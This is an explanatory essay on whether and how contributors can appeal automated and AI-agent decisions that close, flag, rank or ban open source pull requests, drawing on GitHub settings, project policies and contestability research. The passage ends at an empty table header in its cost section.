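# Appeals against automated decisions on open source contributions: what makes them valid

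## How bots and AI agents decide on software contributions

Open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute its code. Many projects also accept changes from strangers. Someone who uses the program finds a fault, writes a correction and sends it to the people who run the project, who decide whether to include it. Until recently, people made nearly all of those decisions. AI coding tools have since made changes easier to write but not easier to review, and projects have responded by leaving part of the decision to software. Some block outsiders with a setting, some run bots that close submissions that break a rule, and a few have AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps) read each submission first. Such software makes mistakes, and a contributor affected by one may want a person to review the decision. Whether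 that request can change the outcome depends a good deal on what made the decision and at what stage.

### From pull request to merge

Contributors usually propose changes through GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. A contributor copies the project (the copy is a "fork"), edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. Maintainers are the people with authority to refuse changes or accept them, which means merging them into the project's own code. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes a model in which anyone can open a pull request, and the maintainers can review it, comment on it, ask for revisions or decline it. GitHub enforces this division by allowing only accounts with "write access" to change the project's code, so other accounts can only propose changes.

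Automated tests usually run before a maintainer reads anything. A continuous integration (CI) service builds the project with the proposed change, runs the project's test suite and posts a pass or failure on the pull request's page. Projects can require a pass before merging. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and they cannot show whether the project wanted the change. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, describes pull requests to tldraw, the drawing software that Ruiz runs, that looked good and passed every check although the contributors did not know the codebase, and later ones that fixed bugs that did not exist.

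The pull request then goes through code review, often in several rounds, before it is merged or closed. A closed pull request normally stays online with its discussion, and a maintainer can reopen it. Many pull requests are never merged or closed and remain in the queue.

An open source licence lets a refused contributor publish the change in their own copy of the project, but it gives nobody outside the project a right to have a change merged into the original. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) proposes principles for policies on AI contributions. Under the principle it calls project autonomy, each project may define for itself which uses of AI are valid. The paper pairs this with a duty for maintainers. They may use AI to summarise or flag a submission, but the decision to accept or reject it should reflect their own assessment. Several of the practices described below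 do not meet this proposed standard.

### Why projects automate

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open source engine for running database queries, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Over the same months, the number of accounts opening their first request there more than tripled. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours. On some autumn days a test job waited more than seven hours to start, compared with a minute or two before, until the project cut the wait back to minutes by running the tests on contributors' own GitHub allowance. Lamb used to hold that the project owed a review to anybody who had taken the trouble to learn the code and prepare a change, because that effort showed commitment. Once a coding agent could produce the same change from a short prompt, submitting one no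 longer showed commitment, and the project no longer had time to review them all.

Maintainers call such submissions "AI slop" when they are low in value, easy to produce and time-consuming to review. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 that maintainers had flagged as slop. It is harder to establish whether DataFusion's experience in the autumn is typical. The best evidence so far comes from *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which studied 294 widely used projects with more than 1.2 million pull requests between 2023 and 2025. The study fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to project 2025 as if the earlier pattern had continued, and compared the projection with what happened.

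Pull requests were 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 extra a week across the sample. The share that projects merged fell, and it fell most for one-time contributors, meaning people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a repository. Their merge rate was 18.18% below the projection in relative terms, or about nine percentage points, which implies a drop from roughly one in two to roughly two in five.

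One-time contributors saw the steepest fall in acceptance, but they sent only about 25 of the 520 additional requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from contributors with more than one submission, a broad group that would include anyone with two submissions as well as the DataFusion account with 12 requests in an afternoon.

The study's design cannot show why the merge rate fell. It has no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, although a placebo test that set the change in January 2024 found no significant effect on pull requests. Newcomers may have submitted worse code, or maintainers and their bots may have rejected more submissions without reading them. Both probably happened, but only the second gives a newcomer with a good change grounds for complaint.

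Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open source practitioners which of 11 responses they would be likely to adopt. Tighter CI checks were the most popular, at 73%. Nearly as many (71%) would be likely to close a submission without review if it showed an obvious warning sign, such as a drastic rewrite or an excessive number of changed files. Bringing in more people to sort submissions got 34%. The preference makes sense because filters are easier to add than volunteers, but it suggests that many of the projects that automate will also have nobody free to handle objections.

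### The points at which software decides

An automated decision is a block, flag, closure, ranking or ban that takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Someone wrote the rule, but for a whole class of submissions. In an agent-mediated decision, a person formally decides but relies on an AI agent's assessment or recommendation. The same AI model can be involved in either kind, depending on whether a project lets it close requests or only advise.

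**Limits on who may submit.** The earliest decision is whether someone may open a pull request at all, and GitHub added most of the settings that control this in 2026. In February it introduced two (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). A project can turn pull requests off entirely, which also hides existing ones, or it can let only collaborators, meaning users with write access, create them, while outsiders can still read and comment. In June GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers set the number, and an outsider who reaches it must close a pull request or have one merged before opening another. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt contributors they trust by adding them to a bypass list. DataFusion chose a cap of three. Since August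 an organisation has been able to apply one cap across all its repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

Nobody judges a submission in any of these cases, because none has been made. The closest thing to individual judgement is the bypass list, which is based on the person rather than the change. Vouch, an experimental system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, applies the same idea to everyone by requiring a trusted maintainer to vouch for people before they can take part.

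A setting can also block people whom its owner never meant to exclude. Seamly, a program for drafting sewing patterns, has a forum where a contributor started the thread *Gatekeeping by limiting pull request submission*. The contributor had opened two pull requests days earlier and protested that the project had stopped accepting new ones from outside the team. The maintainer had misunderstood what the collaborators-only setting did, and switched it back. The complaint worked partly because the contributor had a forum to make it on. Since June, projects have also been able to stop outsiders from opening issues (the public threads where users report faults), through GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026). If a project uses both restrictions, outside contributors have few places left on its GitHub pages to raise anything.

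**Automated checks and CI tests.** LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a bot that closes any outside pull request unless it cites an approved issue assigned to the contributor. The bot lists what is missing and automatically reopens the request once the requirements are met. This decision is fully automated but mild, since the contributor learns exactly what is wrong and can fix it without having to appeal. A failed CI test works in much the same way. However, contributors can't meet LangChain's requirements alone, because a maintainer still has to approve the issue and assign it to them, so human judgement has moved to an earlier step, before anyone writes code.

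**Flags based on the account.** Other filters are based on the sender. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 58% of respondents were likely to mark submissions for extra scrutiny because of signals such as the age of the account, the size of the change or a burst of requests. DataFusion uses a script to flag a "Prolific Author", someone who probably puts minimal effort into each request. Maintainers are then much quicker to close that author's requests if review comments go unanswered or the replies are plainly unedited output from an agent. A person still looks at the case before closing it, but starts with less patience for a flagged author, even a hard-working contributor who happens to be prolific.

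**Closure by rule.** In January 2026, Ruiz announced that tldraw would begin automatically closing every pull request from outsiders, whatever its content. The tldraw team writes its own code with AI, so hostility to AI was not the motive. Ruiz had been using a script that turned one-line notes into polished issue reports, some of which described imaginary bugs. Outsiders had been pointing their own AI tools at those reports and submitting polished fixes for bugs that didn't exist. Nobody in this process knew the project well enough to see that the issues made no sense, and an outsider could hardly be expected to. Ruiz concludes that if writing code is now the easy part, and bad work looks just like good work, then outside code probably has negative value, and outsiders help more by reporting problems and discussing them.

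*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that tldraw's written policy described the closure as temporary, pending better tools from GitHub. GitHub released its collaborators-only setting within a month. In September, *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) still listed tldraw among the projects that refuse outside pull requests. The same article covers Flue, a framework for building agents, which also closes every external pull request automatically. Flue turns bug reports and proposed fixes into issues and feature requests into discussions, so the contributor's idea can still be considered even though the code is dropped.

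Rules this blunt leave little room for error, since the bot only has to identify outsiders, but softer rules leave more. The note-taking application Joplin stopped accepting pull requests from new contributors and said it would close them without review, while still accepting those from long-term contributors. In the thread *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had been contributing for a year had to ask which group they belonged to. It hardly matters whether a bot or a volunteer closes a request without reading it, because in either case nobody has judged it.

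**Closure by an AI agent.** An AI agent closes a submission based on a language model's assessment of it, for instance of whether the problem still exists, rather than on a fixed rule. ClawSweeper, a bot that goes through a project's open submissions, can close them this way. If the model's output triggers the closure directly, the decision is automated, even if the model also prints its reasoning. When a project uses AI only as a first-pass filter, which 48% of the surveyed practitioners were likely to do, the decision may or may not be automated, depending on whether a person sees the submissions the filter holds back.

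**Ranking.** GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* described plans for automated triage that would compare contributions with a project's own guidelines and bring some to the maintainers' attention first. GitHub presented this as support for human decisions, which is true in the narrow sense that ranking does not reject anything. But in a queue of 500, maintainers may never read a request near the bottom, and the contributor is not told that it was ranked low. This makes ranking the hardest of the decisions here to object to, because there is no specific event to challenge. In the same post, GitHub conceded that restrictions on contributions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors who act in good faith, and gave this as the reason for making its controls optional.

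**Bans.** A ban applies to the contributor as well as the change, so it also blocks anything they might send later. The game engine Godot (2026) has what it calls an "auto-ban" from its repository for using autonomous agents or for "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write the code without much understanding of it. A person or a model must still judge whether the work is an agent's or a beginner's before the ban can apply, although the name suggests an automatic penalty. Godot's other new rule requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before submitting a new feature or a significant restructuring of the code. Software could check that threshold by counting the contributor's merged pull requests.

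After any of these, a project can also archive the pull request. In February GitHub had said that deletion of pull requests was "coming soon" as a remedy for spam and abuse, but in July it introduced archiving instead (*Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). Archiving closes and locks a pull request and hides it from everyone except the repository's administrators. Anyone else who follows the link, apparently including the person who wrote the request, gets a "page not found" error. Archiving is better than deletion because it preserves the history, but only the side that made the decision can read it. A person has to order the archiving, but can do so in bulk without having read each request.

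### When an agent advises and a person signs

The fullest account of how agents take part in these decisions comes from the web-hosting company Vercel, which maintains the AI SDK, a popular library for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the series of single-task agents that Vercel built in response. It follows a request for a way to exclude particular websites from an AI's web search. One agent classified the request and posted its reasons. Another wrote a small test program, which failed, confirming that the feature was missing, and then drafted a specification. The next agent wrote the code and opened a pull request. A reviewing agent rated the risks (low for side effects, none for performance, low for compatibility with older versions)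 and approved the pull request. Finally, Grammel read the evidence and the code, and merged it.

A human approves every merge at Vercel, and this approval seems to have been a real decision based on good evidence. It is less clear whether a human also decides refusals. In July the system accounted for over 75% of all issue closures, but that figure does not separate issues closed because a person had merged a fix from issues an agent had judged invalid. Grammel and Dodds state that a human stays in control throughout, but the rule they spell out concerns merging. They also don't report how often reviewers disagree with agents, which would be the most useful number for judging how much human approval adds.

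Lamb observes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests on what seems to be nothing more than a coding agent's approval. A refusal could come about the same way, and the contributor would see only a maintainer's name on it. A person would formally have made the decision, but under the principle that Robles and German propose, it would not count as the maintainer's own assessment.

The web framework Astro uses agents to reproduce a reported bug, diagnose it and prepare a fix. The agents then post a summary with the full logs and a trial version for the reporter to install. The system opens a pull request only if the reporter confirms that the fix works. In *How we built a software factory*, Phillips reports that this process cut open issues from over 200 to about 30 without automatically closing old ones. Bug reports are easier to verify than a stranger's code, so the result may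 not carry over to pull requests. But it does show that a project can use agents to cut its backlog and still let outsiders tell the agent it is wrong.

### What the written policies cover

Most projects have no written policy on AI contributions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular repositories on GitHub and found an AI policy in 118. Of those, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required a human to stay involved. In a larger follow-up, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, counted 188 countermeasures against slop across 281 policies. Aggressive closing of pull requests made up 48.4% of them, banning or blocking users 20.8%, and barring fully autonomous agents 13.8%.

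Robles and German compared the policies of 209 projects and recorded how each one enforces its rules, as rejection, a label, extra review, a warning, a ban, or none. They had no category for appeals, which does not prove that none of the policies offers one. But they built their list of categories by reading policies from randomly chosen projects until nothing new turned up, which took twelve. They then had an AI model apply the list to the rest, with an open question about anything else worth mentioning, and checked every result by hand. This process would probably have turned up a common appeal procedure. In policies that allow AI on conditions, most of the duties they found fall on the contributor, who must understand the change, explain it and answer for it.

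## What counts as an appeal

An appeal is a request, on stated grounds, for someone with the power to change a past decision to re-examine it and give an answer.

Suppose a bot closes a pull request for lacking test results, although the results are in the description under a heading the bot did not recognise. The contributor points this out in a comment. A maintainer finds the results, reopens the request and replies that the bot was wrong. This is an appeal, even though it takes only a couple of minutes and nobody has to call it one. It would still be an appeal if the maintainer had found that the results came from an older version of the code and left the request closed with a note explaining why. A successful appeal only returns the request to the queue, and a maintainer may still refuse it because the project doesn't want the change.

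### The five parts

An objection made before a decision is useful, but it is not an appeal. Australian administrative law, which governs how government departments make decisions about individuals, provides for both. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes good practice there as warning people of a likely adverse decision and letting them respond, then telling them how to seek a review once the decision is made. A bot that posts a warning a week before it closes a request gives contributors the same chance to respond early. This can prevent a mistake, but it doesn't help contributors who are away that week.

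The ground of an appeal is the kind of error that the contributor alleges. It may be an error of fact (the tests are there), of rule (the project exempts documentation changes), of procedure (the bot skipped the warning that the project promises) or in the rule itself (the age of an account is irrelevant to the code). Without a ground, a maintainer has to review everything again to find the possible error, and few volunteers will. But contributors can only state a ground if they know why the project refused them. Lyons and colleagues cite teachers in Houston whose school district had used a statistical model to evaluate them and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the model kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this secrecy left them unable to meaningfully challenge the dismissals.

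The second examination has to address the ground for the appeal. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, a study of the European right to contest automated decisions, points out that a qualified person could check that a system had worked correctly and confirm its output without any real exchange with the person affected. In that case, a human has intervened without considering the objection.

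Someone in a project's chat channel may agree that the bot was wrong but have no power to change the outcome. That power can be indirect. An Australian court that reviews a government decision cannot replace it with its own, but it can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Similarly, a project could give someone the power to make a maintainer reconsider.

Finally, without an answer, the contributor cannot tell a refusal from neglect, and does not know whether to revise the change or give up on it. Silence also discourages other people from appealing. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal against the removal of their posts. Some said this was because they did not expect a response.

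### What resembles an appeal

Few objections from contributors have all five parts. In their study of slop, Raskin and colleagues found that contributors protested in 4.1% of cases, but they counted everything from asking maintainers to reopen the request to lashing out at them. Contributors can also respond in other ways, some of which work better than an appeal.

**An explanation** gives a reason for a decision but no way to act on it. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that challenges are arbitrary without explanations, and that explanations are only passive information if nobody can use them to challenge a decision. A bot could post a model's detailed reasoning under a closed and locked pull request, but this would not help the contributor get the decision examined again.

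Some researchers study recourse, by which they mean telling people what they could change to get a different result. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability* that this idea assumes the decision was correct. LangChain's bot offers this kind of recourse by listing missing requirements, but the list does not help a contributor who had met them all along.

**A repeat run of the same check** corrects only random errors. *Pull Requests*, part of the contributor guide for the desktop application framework Electron, warns that a check can fail because a test is unreliable or the testing service is faulty. Only core maintainers can restart the tests, so a contributor who suspects a wrong result has to ask them. If the test itself is wrong, it will fail again for the same reason. Repeating a language model's assessment is even less informative, because its output can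 vary between runs and a favourable second verdict may be luck. The guide also requires someone to inspect each failure by hand, which is much closer to an appeal than a repeat run is.

**Resubmission** starts a new case and leaves the old decision standing. The same bot applies the same rule to the new request. If a filter also counts how many requests a contributor opens, resubmitting can hurt the contributor's chances.

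**A bug report about the bot** asks for a repair to the software. Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, in *The Right to Contestation*, treat contestation as a descendant of repair, and a comment that the bot overlooks test results under certain headings could be both a bug report and an appeal. But a maintainer may fix the bot without reopening the closed request, or reopen the request without fixing the bot. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which Lyons and colleagues recount, shows the harm that can follow when successful appeals don't lead to repairs. An automated system compared welfare payments with tax returns and billed people for supposed debts. A tribunal overturned some of the debts because of faults in the whole system, yet the government kept using it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action, and many of the people billed had never contested anything.

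**A public complaint** may state a good ground, but nobody who reads it has to examine the decision or reply. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) asks whether public protest belongs within the study of contestable AI, citing the British students who demonstrated in 2020 against the algorithm that set their exam grades. A public complaint about a single pull request counts as an appeal if it reaches someone who can change the decision and that person looks into it. The forum post about Seamly became an appeal in this way.

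**Forking**, or copying a project and continuing it separately, is an exit rather than an appeal. It needs nobody's permission, but the original decision stands and the contributor has to keep the copy up to date. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes using agents to merge hundreds of agent-written pull requests into a fork of Transformers, the company's widely used library of AI models. When the team ran three small models on three standard benchmarks, the fork scored exactly the same as the original. Either the changes were harmless or the benchmarks did not test the changed code. In both cases, the changes were in the fork and not in the library that everybody else installs. A fork is enough for a contributor who only needs a fix on their own machine, but not for one who wants the project's other users to have it.

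### Review afterwards or a system built for challenge

A decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its outcomes and get them changed. Appeals are one way to provide contestability, and scholars disagree about how much else it requires.

On the legal reading, an appeal is a way to get a decision reviewed. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on a set of ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published responses that discussed it. Most respondents expected a review to happen after the decision, through the kinds of complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts that already handle human decisions. Together, the responses describe a process in which people first learn of the decision, the reasons for it and the possibility of contesting it. Those who contest it need a clear route to a review,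 which produces a new decision that may itself be open to challenge. Before this can work, someone has to settle what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what type of review they get. The government's draft would have let people contest the use or output of an algorithm. Many respondents wanted to add its design, its training data or the human role in the decision, and one wanted people to be able to contest an algorithm that might affect them in future.

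Sarra's version of the legal reading is more demanding. The word "contest" goes back to the Roman *litis contestatio*, the point in a lawsuit at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute. Sarra concludes that contesting a decision requires a hearing for both sides, a chance to bring evidence, and a judgment from someone equally distant from each, so giving an opinion or asking for a human check is not enough. Few volunteer projects could provide such a judge, since the maintainers who hear the objection usually also run the bot.

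Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that a means of contesting decisions must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. People may lack the information to use a right to human review, and the reviewer may introduce new biases. Almada therefore wants a sample of affected people to help design the system, which should expose problems early and leave fewer decisions to contest.

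Researchers who have turned this approach into design guidance recommend five features for a system and six practices for the people responsible for it. The features are safeguards on what the system can do alone, controls for correcting or overriding it, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the whole system. The practices are assessing harms in advance, debating the design with those affected, testing during development, monitoring after release, training users, and accepting outside oversight. Of these eleven items, the request for human review is the closest to an appeal.

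Moreira and colleagues use "by design" in another sense. For them it applies when the underlying model is transparent and the means of challenge are part of the system, while an opaque model can be contested only "post hoc", through approximate explanations, audits or appeals. By that standard, a bot that runs a short published script is a better candidate for contestability by design than an agent built on a language model. They also propose a formula for how contestable a system is:

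*C = αE + βS + γ · min(R)*

*E* records whether every explanation gives each person affected something to act on. *S* records whether each of them has at least one decision they could challenge successfully. *R* is a person's success rate, and the last term depends on whoever wins least often. The Greek letters are weights. Counting success makes some sense, because a procedure that nobody wins is suspect. But a project whose bot seldom makes mistakes would score lower, since most appeals there would rightly fail. *S* is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only one winnable decision per person.

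Review after the decision is the better starting point for a volunteer project, because contributors can see a closure and comment on it, and maintainers have nothing to review until somebody objects. This can still be too much work. In the Australian consultation, the software company Adobe warned that internal review could burden small businesses, and unpaid maintainers have less time to spare than most businesses.

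Contestability by design is useful mainly because it can reduce the number of appeals. Hugging Face's *Pull request checks* describes automated rules for how contributors should structure model code in Transformers. A contributor who thinks a rule needs an exception can add a short comment beside the flagged line. The exception then becomes part of the proposed change, where any reviewer can see it and disagree, and no maintainer has to hear an objection first. This works for a rule about code structure because somebody reads the code later, but it would not work for a spam filter because spammers could exempt themselves too.

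### Three messages from bots

Raskin and colleagues quote messages that three projects' bots post on pull requests.

Electron tells contributors, "If you believe your PR was closed in error, we welcome you to resubmit." There is a decision, and the project admits that it may be wrong, but the other four parts of an appeal are missing. Contributors aren't told where to explain the error, and a resubmitted pull request is examined as a new one, without a review of the earlier closure. Electron doesn't promise that anyone will reconsider the original or reply. A maintainer might well read the resubmission more carefully, but the contributor can't know that.

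Refined GitHub is a browser extension that adds features to GitHub's pages. Its bot tells some contributors that their request looks AI-generated, and in one message it adds, "If you're human and tested it, include a screenshot/video/gif". This comes closer to an appeal because the contributor has a decision to contest, one permitted ground for contesting it, and instructions on what evidence to provide. The quoted wording does not make clear whether a person will look at the screenshot, whether that person can reverse the decision, or whether the contributor will hear back.

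The evidence also does not quite match the accusation. A commenter in OpenStreetMap's *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?* recommends demanding the same evidence as a filter, because a screenshot or short video shows that the contributor has a working setup and that somebody has looked at the result. This is evidence of testing, which is probably what maintainers care about most, but it does not show who wrote the code. A person who wrote every line by hand may have nothing to show if the change has no visible effect.

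The Transformers bot lists common reasons for its flags, including a new GitHub account and an unusually high number of forks within 24 hours. A flag is a decision, and the list gives the contributor some basis for a ground of appeal, but it covers flags in general, so the contributor has to guess which reason applied. The quoted text doesn't mention a second examination, anyone with the power to remove the flag, or an answer to the contributor. Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* doesn't provide for these either. It says maintainers will probably close requests that appear agent-written without reviewing them, and may block people who send them repeatedly or maliciously, but it gives no way to dispute a closure or a block.

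Raskin and colleagues found this message on a pull request that they also list among those a maintainer closed without comment. The contributor therefore received general reasons for the bot's flag but no reason for the closure. Hugging Face had considered blocking people by account age but was wary because that would shut out newcomers. A flag is milder than a block, but the two may seem the same to a newcomer whose flagged request is then closed without comment. This contributor needs an appeal more than the other two do, because adding a screenshot or resubmitting won't make the account any older.

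### Changes that nobody reads

Sometimes a pull request stays open with no bot flag, no maintainer comment, and no decision to appeal against. The author can't tell whether somebody glanced at the title and moved on, a ranking put the request near the bottom of the queue, or nobody has seen it.

In an older template for Transformers pull requests, Hugging Face told authors that someone would review their work shortly, and to mention the same reviewers again if a week passed without a review, because notifications sometimes get lost. Such a reminder is a request for a first review, so it is not an appeal. Hugging Face could reasonably assume that silence was accidental when the team could keep up. By the spring of 2026, Transformers was receiving more pull requests a day than its maintainers could review, and a second notification does little to solve that problem.

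A project could turn the silence into a decision by having a bot close any pull request that nobody has picked up after, say, 90 days. The author would then have a date and a reason, but the reason would be that nobody had time, and if that is true, an appeal has no error to correct. Tldraw's policy of closing every outside pull request is harsher but spares people the wait. Volunteers do not owe anyone a review unless they have promised one, as the Transformers template did. An author can hold a project to such a promise, but would get a first review rather than an appeal.

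## Who is owed an appeal, and for which decisions

An open source licence gives nobody a right to an appeal, so the case for one has to rest on fairness or on the project's own interest. Maintainers have a reasonable objection to every step of that case, and together the objections leave a much narrower duty than it first suggests. The argument is that projects invite strangers to send in work under published rules, and the strangers spend time relying on those rules. Software that applies the rules makes mistakes that its owners can't see, and the mistakes fall hardest on newcomers. So when a contributor says that the software got it wrong, somebody should look again.

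### The argument and its objections

Projects invite work. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, written for a popular Python library that draws charts, encourages people who can fix a problem themselves to consider opening a pull request right away. The project also labels some tasks "good first issue" and documents them for beginners. Inviting a contribution doesn't oblige maintainers to merge it, but a contributor who appeals need only ask them to follow the project's own rules, whether or not they want the change.

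How much this helps a contributor depends on how specific the rule is. Under Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, maintainers may close any issue or pull request that is not useful or productive, whether or not AI was involved. Hardly any closure could breach a rule that broad. A project could write all its rules this broadly to avoid appeals, but contributors would have little idea what to prepare, and maintainers would probably receive more of the submissions they were trying to keep out.

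The second step is that contributors rely on the rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an implicit social contract in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give their attention in return. It cites a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues of people whose pull requests were not accepted. About 30% said the experience demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. Common reasons for refusal were duplicated work and a poor fit with the project's direction, and an appeal would seldom change either.

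Being free to fork a project doesn't make up for everything a refused contributor loses. A fork preserves the code, but it doesn't give back the weekend spent learning how the original worked, and it doesn't lift a ban. Forking is the usual reply, but a better one is that contributors no longer all rely on the rules to the same degree. Someone who reads the guide, runs the tests and writes up the results has relied on them a good deal, while someone who typed one prompt has hardly relied on them and loses almost nothing when a bot closes the result.

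The third step concerns errors that maintainers don't see. They notice the bad pull requests that a filter lets through, because somebody has to read them, but the good ones it closes cause no failing tests or user complaints. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that maintainers should let a tool act without human review only after measurements in their own project show an acceptable error rate, and that these measurements should include useful contributions wrongly rejected.

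A project could estimate the share of closures that are wrong from spot checks. Reading 20 random closures a month at 15 minutes each would take five hours. But if 5% of all closures were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors 36% of the time (0.95^20), so the checks would need to run for several months. Appeals find errors faster because the person who knows the change best points to the mistake. But they miss contributors who give up without appealing, so a project that receives few appeals can't conclude that its bot is accurate.

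Maintainers can answer that projects are autonomous, and that a project may choose to lose some good changes to save time. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, a discussion about first-time contributors to a scientific computing library, one participant would close such contributions without further discussion, arguing that low-effort requests are unwelcome. Autonomy justifies that choice if the project announces it. But it is a poor defence of a bot that closes contributions the project's own rules would have kept open, because those closures go against what the project chose.

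The claim about newcomers has the weakest evidence. *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025) compared how maintainers and contributors see code review, and found that bias towards familiar people disproportionately affects underrepresented groups and discourages them from taking part. Yang (2016), in *Understanding Human Factors and Social Aspects in Modern Code Review*, surveyed developers of OpenStack, a large cloud computing project. Among those who had submitted changes, 85% thought the reviews were fair, and complaints included delay, favouritism and the treatment of newcomers. Among reviewers, 97% thought their own reviews were fair. The two groups were judging different things, but the gap suggests that unfairness is easier to notice when receiving a review than when giving one.

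Both studies are about human reviewers. A bot that only checks for a linked issue applies the same test to everyone, so newcomers may fare better with it than with people. A filter based on account age builds reviewers' preference for established contributors into the rule. Neither study measured how often bots wrongly close newcomers' work.

Maintainers can answer newcomers' claims by pointing out that volunteers' time is scarce. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues, who found that casual contributors were 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits (recorded changes to the code). On those figures, an hour spent hearing a casual contributor's appeal brings in very little code on average. That hour can be worthwhile only because a few of these people stay and become maintainers, which is also why projects write tasks for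 beginners.

Even granting these objections, a project that publishes a specific rule and enforces it with software owes a second look to a contributor who can point to a mistake in how the rule was applied. It does not have to do this for someone who disagrees with its taste, or who submitted a change after the project announced that it would not read any.

### What contributors and reviewers regard as fair

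German and colleagues proposed a framework, which Rahman and colleagues use, with four kinds of fairness in code review. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, including whose work gets reviewed. Procedural fairness requires the project to apply its rules consistently. Interpersonal fairness is about treating people with respect, and informational fairness is about explaining decisions to them. A bot can do well on some of these and badly on others. One that politely closes every outside pull request and explains why is consistent, respectful and informative, but it gives outsiders none of the reviewers' attention. One that thanks a contributor and then closes a valid pull request is polite, but its decision is wrong.

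Researchers usually treat the chance to appeal as part of procedural fairness. *It is Giving Major Satisfaction* (2024), a study of software practitioners, measured procedural fairness with seven questions about decisions such as code reviews and task assignments. One was whether respondents had been able to appeal the outcome. The others were whether they could express their views and influence the result, and whether the procedures were consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information. Since appeal is one item of seven, an accurate, consistent bot could score fairly well without offering it. The questionnaire was about people's jobs, where a bad decision can affect pay, so its standard may be too demanding for a hobby project.

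Baltes and colleagues approach appeals differently, by comparing reviewers' time to a shared pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal, but all the herders suffer from overgrazing. Similarly, each contributor gains from another AI-written change, but reviewers have to check it. People normally use this comparison to argue for restrictions, but Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had kept shared resources going, found that they also needed a way to settle disputes. In her wording, it had to be rapid, local and low in cost.

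Baltes and colleagues turn this principle into a simple procedure. A reviewer who doesn't understand part of a change can ask the contributor to explain the changed lines and how the tests demonstrate the intended behaviour. A contributor who thinks this request or a rejection is unjustified can ask a designated maintainer or team lead to decide. Contributors and reviewers should agree on the evidence requirements together, and either side can challenge the requirements themselves by opening an issue to propose a change.

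Ostrom's principle fits regular contributors better than strangers. She mostly studied people such as farmers and fishers who depended on the resource and would meet again next season, so they had reasons to behave well in a dispute. A person with one pull request and no plans to return has fewer such reasons.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about their work as reviewers. Of these, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they took to be largely AI-written. The survey asked how they handled suspected "drive-by" submissions, meaning AI-assisted pull requests from newcomers who show little commitment to the project. Most (55.6%) would ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding before a review, and 38.1% would want them to join the issue discussion first. Only 12.6% would close work that looked like unmodified AI output.

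Written policies are harsher than the respondents' answers. Aggressive closing made up nearly half of the countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted. Rahman and colleagues offer two explanations. Individual reviewers may prefer to leave contributors some recourse while busy projects write closing into their policies, or the respondents may have given answers that made them look good.

From these answers, Rahman and colleagues develop the idea of recoverable access. On this view, fairness requires giving contributors a clear path into review, though not identical treatment, without obliging maintainers to do unlimited checking and explaining. A project may close a request with a standard message if the message explains what is missing and how to proceed, for example by reopening the request with evidence.

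Like the list that LangChain's bot posts, such a message helps only contributors who left something out, and the rest still need a person to look again. The survey also suggests that automatic closure deprives newcomers of their best chance to show they are credible, because they can't respond to feedback if a bot closes the request before a reviewer sees it. Of ten possible signs that a newcomer's AI-written request was credible, respondents valued a professional response to initial feedback most, with 82.4% rating it highly or extremely influential, compared with 81.2% for testing evidence and 23.4% for an active GitHub profile.

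### What appeals would cost

Maintainers are most likely to object that they lack the time to handle appeals. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a busy project's bot closes 500 pull requests a month and that each appeal takes a maintainer 15 minutes to read, check and answer. The hours spent on appeals each month are then the number of closures, times the share that people appeal, times 15, divided by 60.

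| Share of closures appealed | Appeals a month | Maintainer hours a month |
|---|---|---|
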